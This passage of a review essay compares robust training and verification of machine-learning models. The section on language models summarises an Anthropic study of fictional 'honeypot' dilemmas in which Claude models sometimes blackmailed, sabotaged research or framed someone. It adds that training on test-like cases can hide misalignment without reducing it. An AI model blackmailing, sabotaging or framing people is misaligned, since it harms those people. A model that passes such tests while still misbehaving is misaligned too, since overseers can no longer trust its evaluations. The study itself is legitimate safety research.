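Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, go further by choosing an architecture that makes both training and checking tractable. Their networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU units and predict a number, such as a building's hourly energy use. Before training, they draw random vectors that fix the possible patterns of active and inactive units for each input. They then turn each input into a longer list, with a copy of the input for every unit that would be active and zeros elsewhere. The prediction is a linear function of this list, so training becomes a form of linear regression.

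The regression minimises the average absolute error plus the radius times the norm of the weights. This problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best weights without getting stuck in a worse local minimum. Pallage and Lesage-Landry criticise other robust training methods, including those of Sagawa et al. and Bai et al., for lacking this guarantee. After training, a separate program searches for the largest change in output that a small change in input can cause. Pallage and Lesage-Landry used this program to show that robust training made their networks more stable.

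The method has two limits. The networks had fewer than 300 units and were trained on fewer than 3,000 examples. The Wasserstein ball also surrounds the longer lists, not the original inputs. If a small change to an input switches a unit on, a copy of the input replaces a block of zeros in the list. Two inputs that are close together can therefore have lists that are far apart, so a radius in one space can't be used as a radius in the other.

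### Does the robustness transfer?

Robust training is useful only if the model does better on data it is later given. An early study, *OoD-Bench* (2021), compared many algorithms designed for distribution shift and divided the shifts into two kinds. In a *diversity shift*, new features appear, such as a different style of drawing. In a *correlation shift*, a familiar feature stops predicting the label, as when waterbirds appear on land. Most algorithms beat ordinary training on at most one kind. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no algorithm had yet produced large improvements across many kinds of shift.

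The satellite images in Li and colleagues' study provide a small example with a real shift. Two of the four networks had the same DenseNet architecture, but one was trained in the ordinary way and the other with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across sources. On the later images, the second network was about two points less accurate, both overall and in Africa, although its average loss in Africa was lower.

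The choice of ambiguity set also matters. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to predict income from census records in which every level of education was equally common, then tested them on the original population. Ordinary training reached 55% accuracy on average and 8% on the worst group. Standard distributionally robust training also did very badly. A method that allowed for uncertainty within each group did better than both, but the shift between training and test data was artificial.

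Part of the gain from robust training may have little to do with shift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) compared robust with ordinary regression on data with various amounts of artificial corruption. In the perturbed tests with quadratic loss, the robust method's loss was 10% lower when the chance of a perturbation was zero and 11% lower when it was 25%. A penalty on steep slopes can help with any new data by reducing overfitting, which probably explains most of this advantage.

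Ordinary training can also be robust enough when constraints rule out most solutions. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that it tends to cope with moderate distribution shifts in such problems. An unrepresentative sample is less likely to lead to a bad solution when there are few to choose from.

Newer models still do much worse on some groups than on average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results on five tabular datasets, where an ordinary neural network scored 72.1% on average and 44.7% on the worst group. TabICL, a model pretrained for tabular data, scored 73.6% and 47.5%.

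### Training language models on cases like the test

For language models, the clearest recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied "honeypots", fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

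The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

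A very different dataset, called "difficult advice", worked better. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, so the model has no opportunity to misbehave through its own actions. This data matched the best result on the honeypots with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Response quality mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved in 19% of honeypots.

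Robust behaviour can therefore transfer to situations unlike the training data, but a good score on the test that guided the training doesn't show that it has. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

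### Whether to train, check or do both

People who favour training for robustness can argue that it makes proofs possible. Without it, the verifier proved nothing about the first ten images for any of Melis and colleagues' teachers, and Wicker and colleagues' fairness bounds were vacuous or nearly so. Pallage and Lesage-Landry argue that a model designed for robustness is more likely to pass verification.

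The opposing view is that training a model for robustness doesn't guarantee it, so someone still has to check the model. Group-robust training failed on CelebA even though the model almost perfectly satisfied the training objective. Melis and colleagues warn that adversarially trained networks often do worse than expected against stronger attacks.

The two views are compatible, and the best per-input certificates come from doing both. The disagreement is over how much accuracy to give up for a proof. At radius 8/255, the student that the verifier could handle misclassified 46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 26% for its teacher. A hospital that rarely faces deliberate attacks would probably lose more from those extra errors than it gained from the proof.

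Many users can't retrain a model to make it more robust. Yu and colleagues point out that retraining can be too expensive, and that for a rare disease there may not be enough data to train on. Evaluation can still help these users decide where to use a model or which of several to choose.

For known groups, both training and checking are cheap, so there is little reason to skip either.
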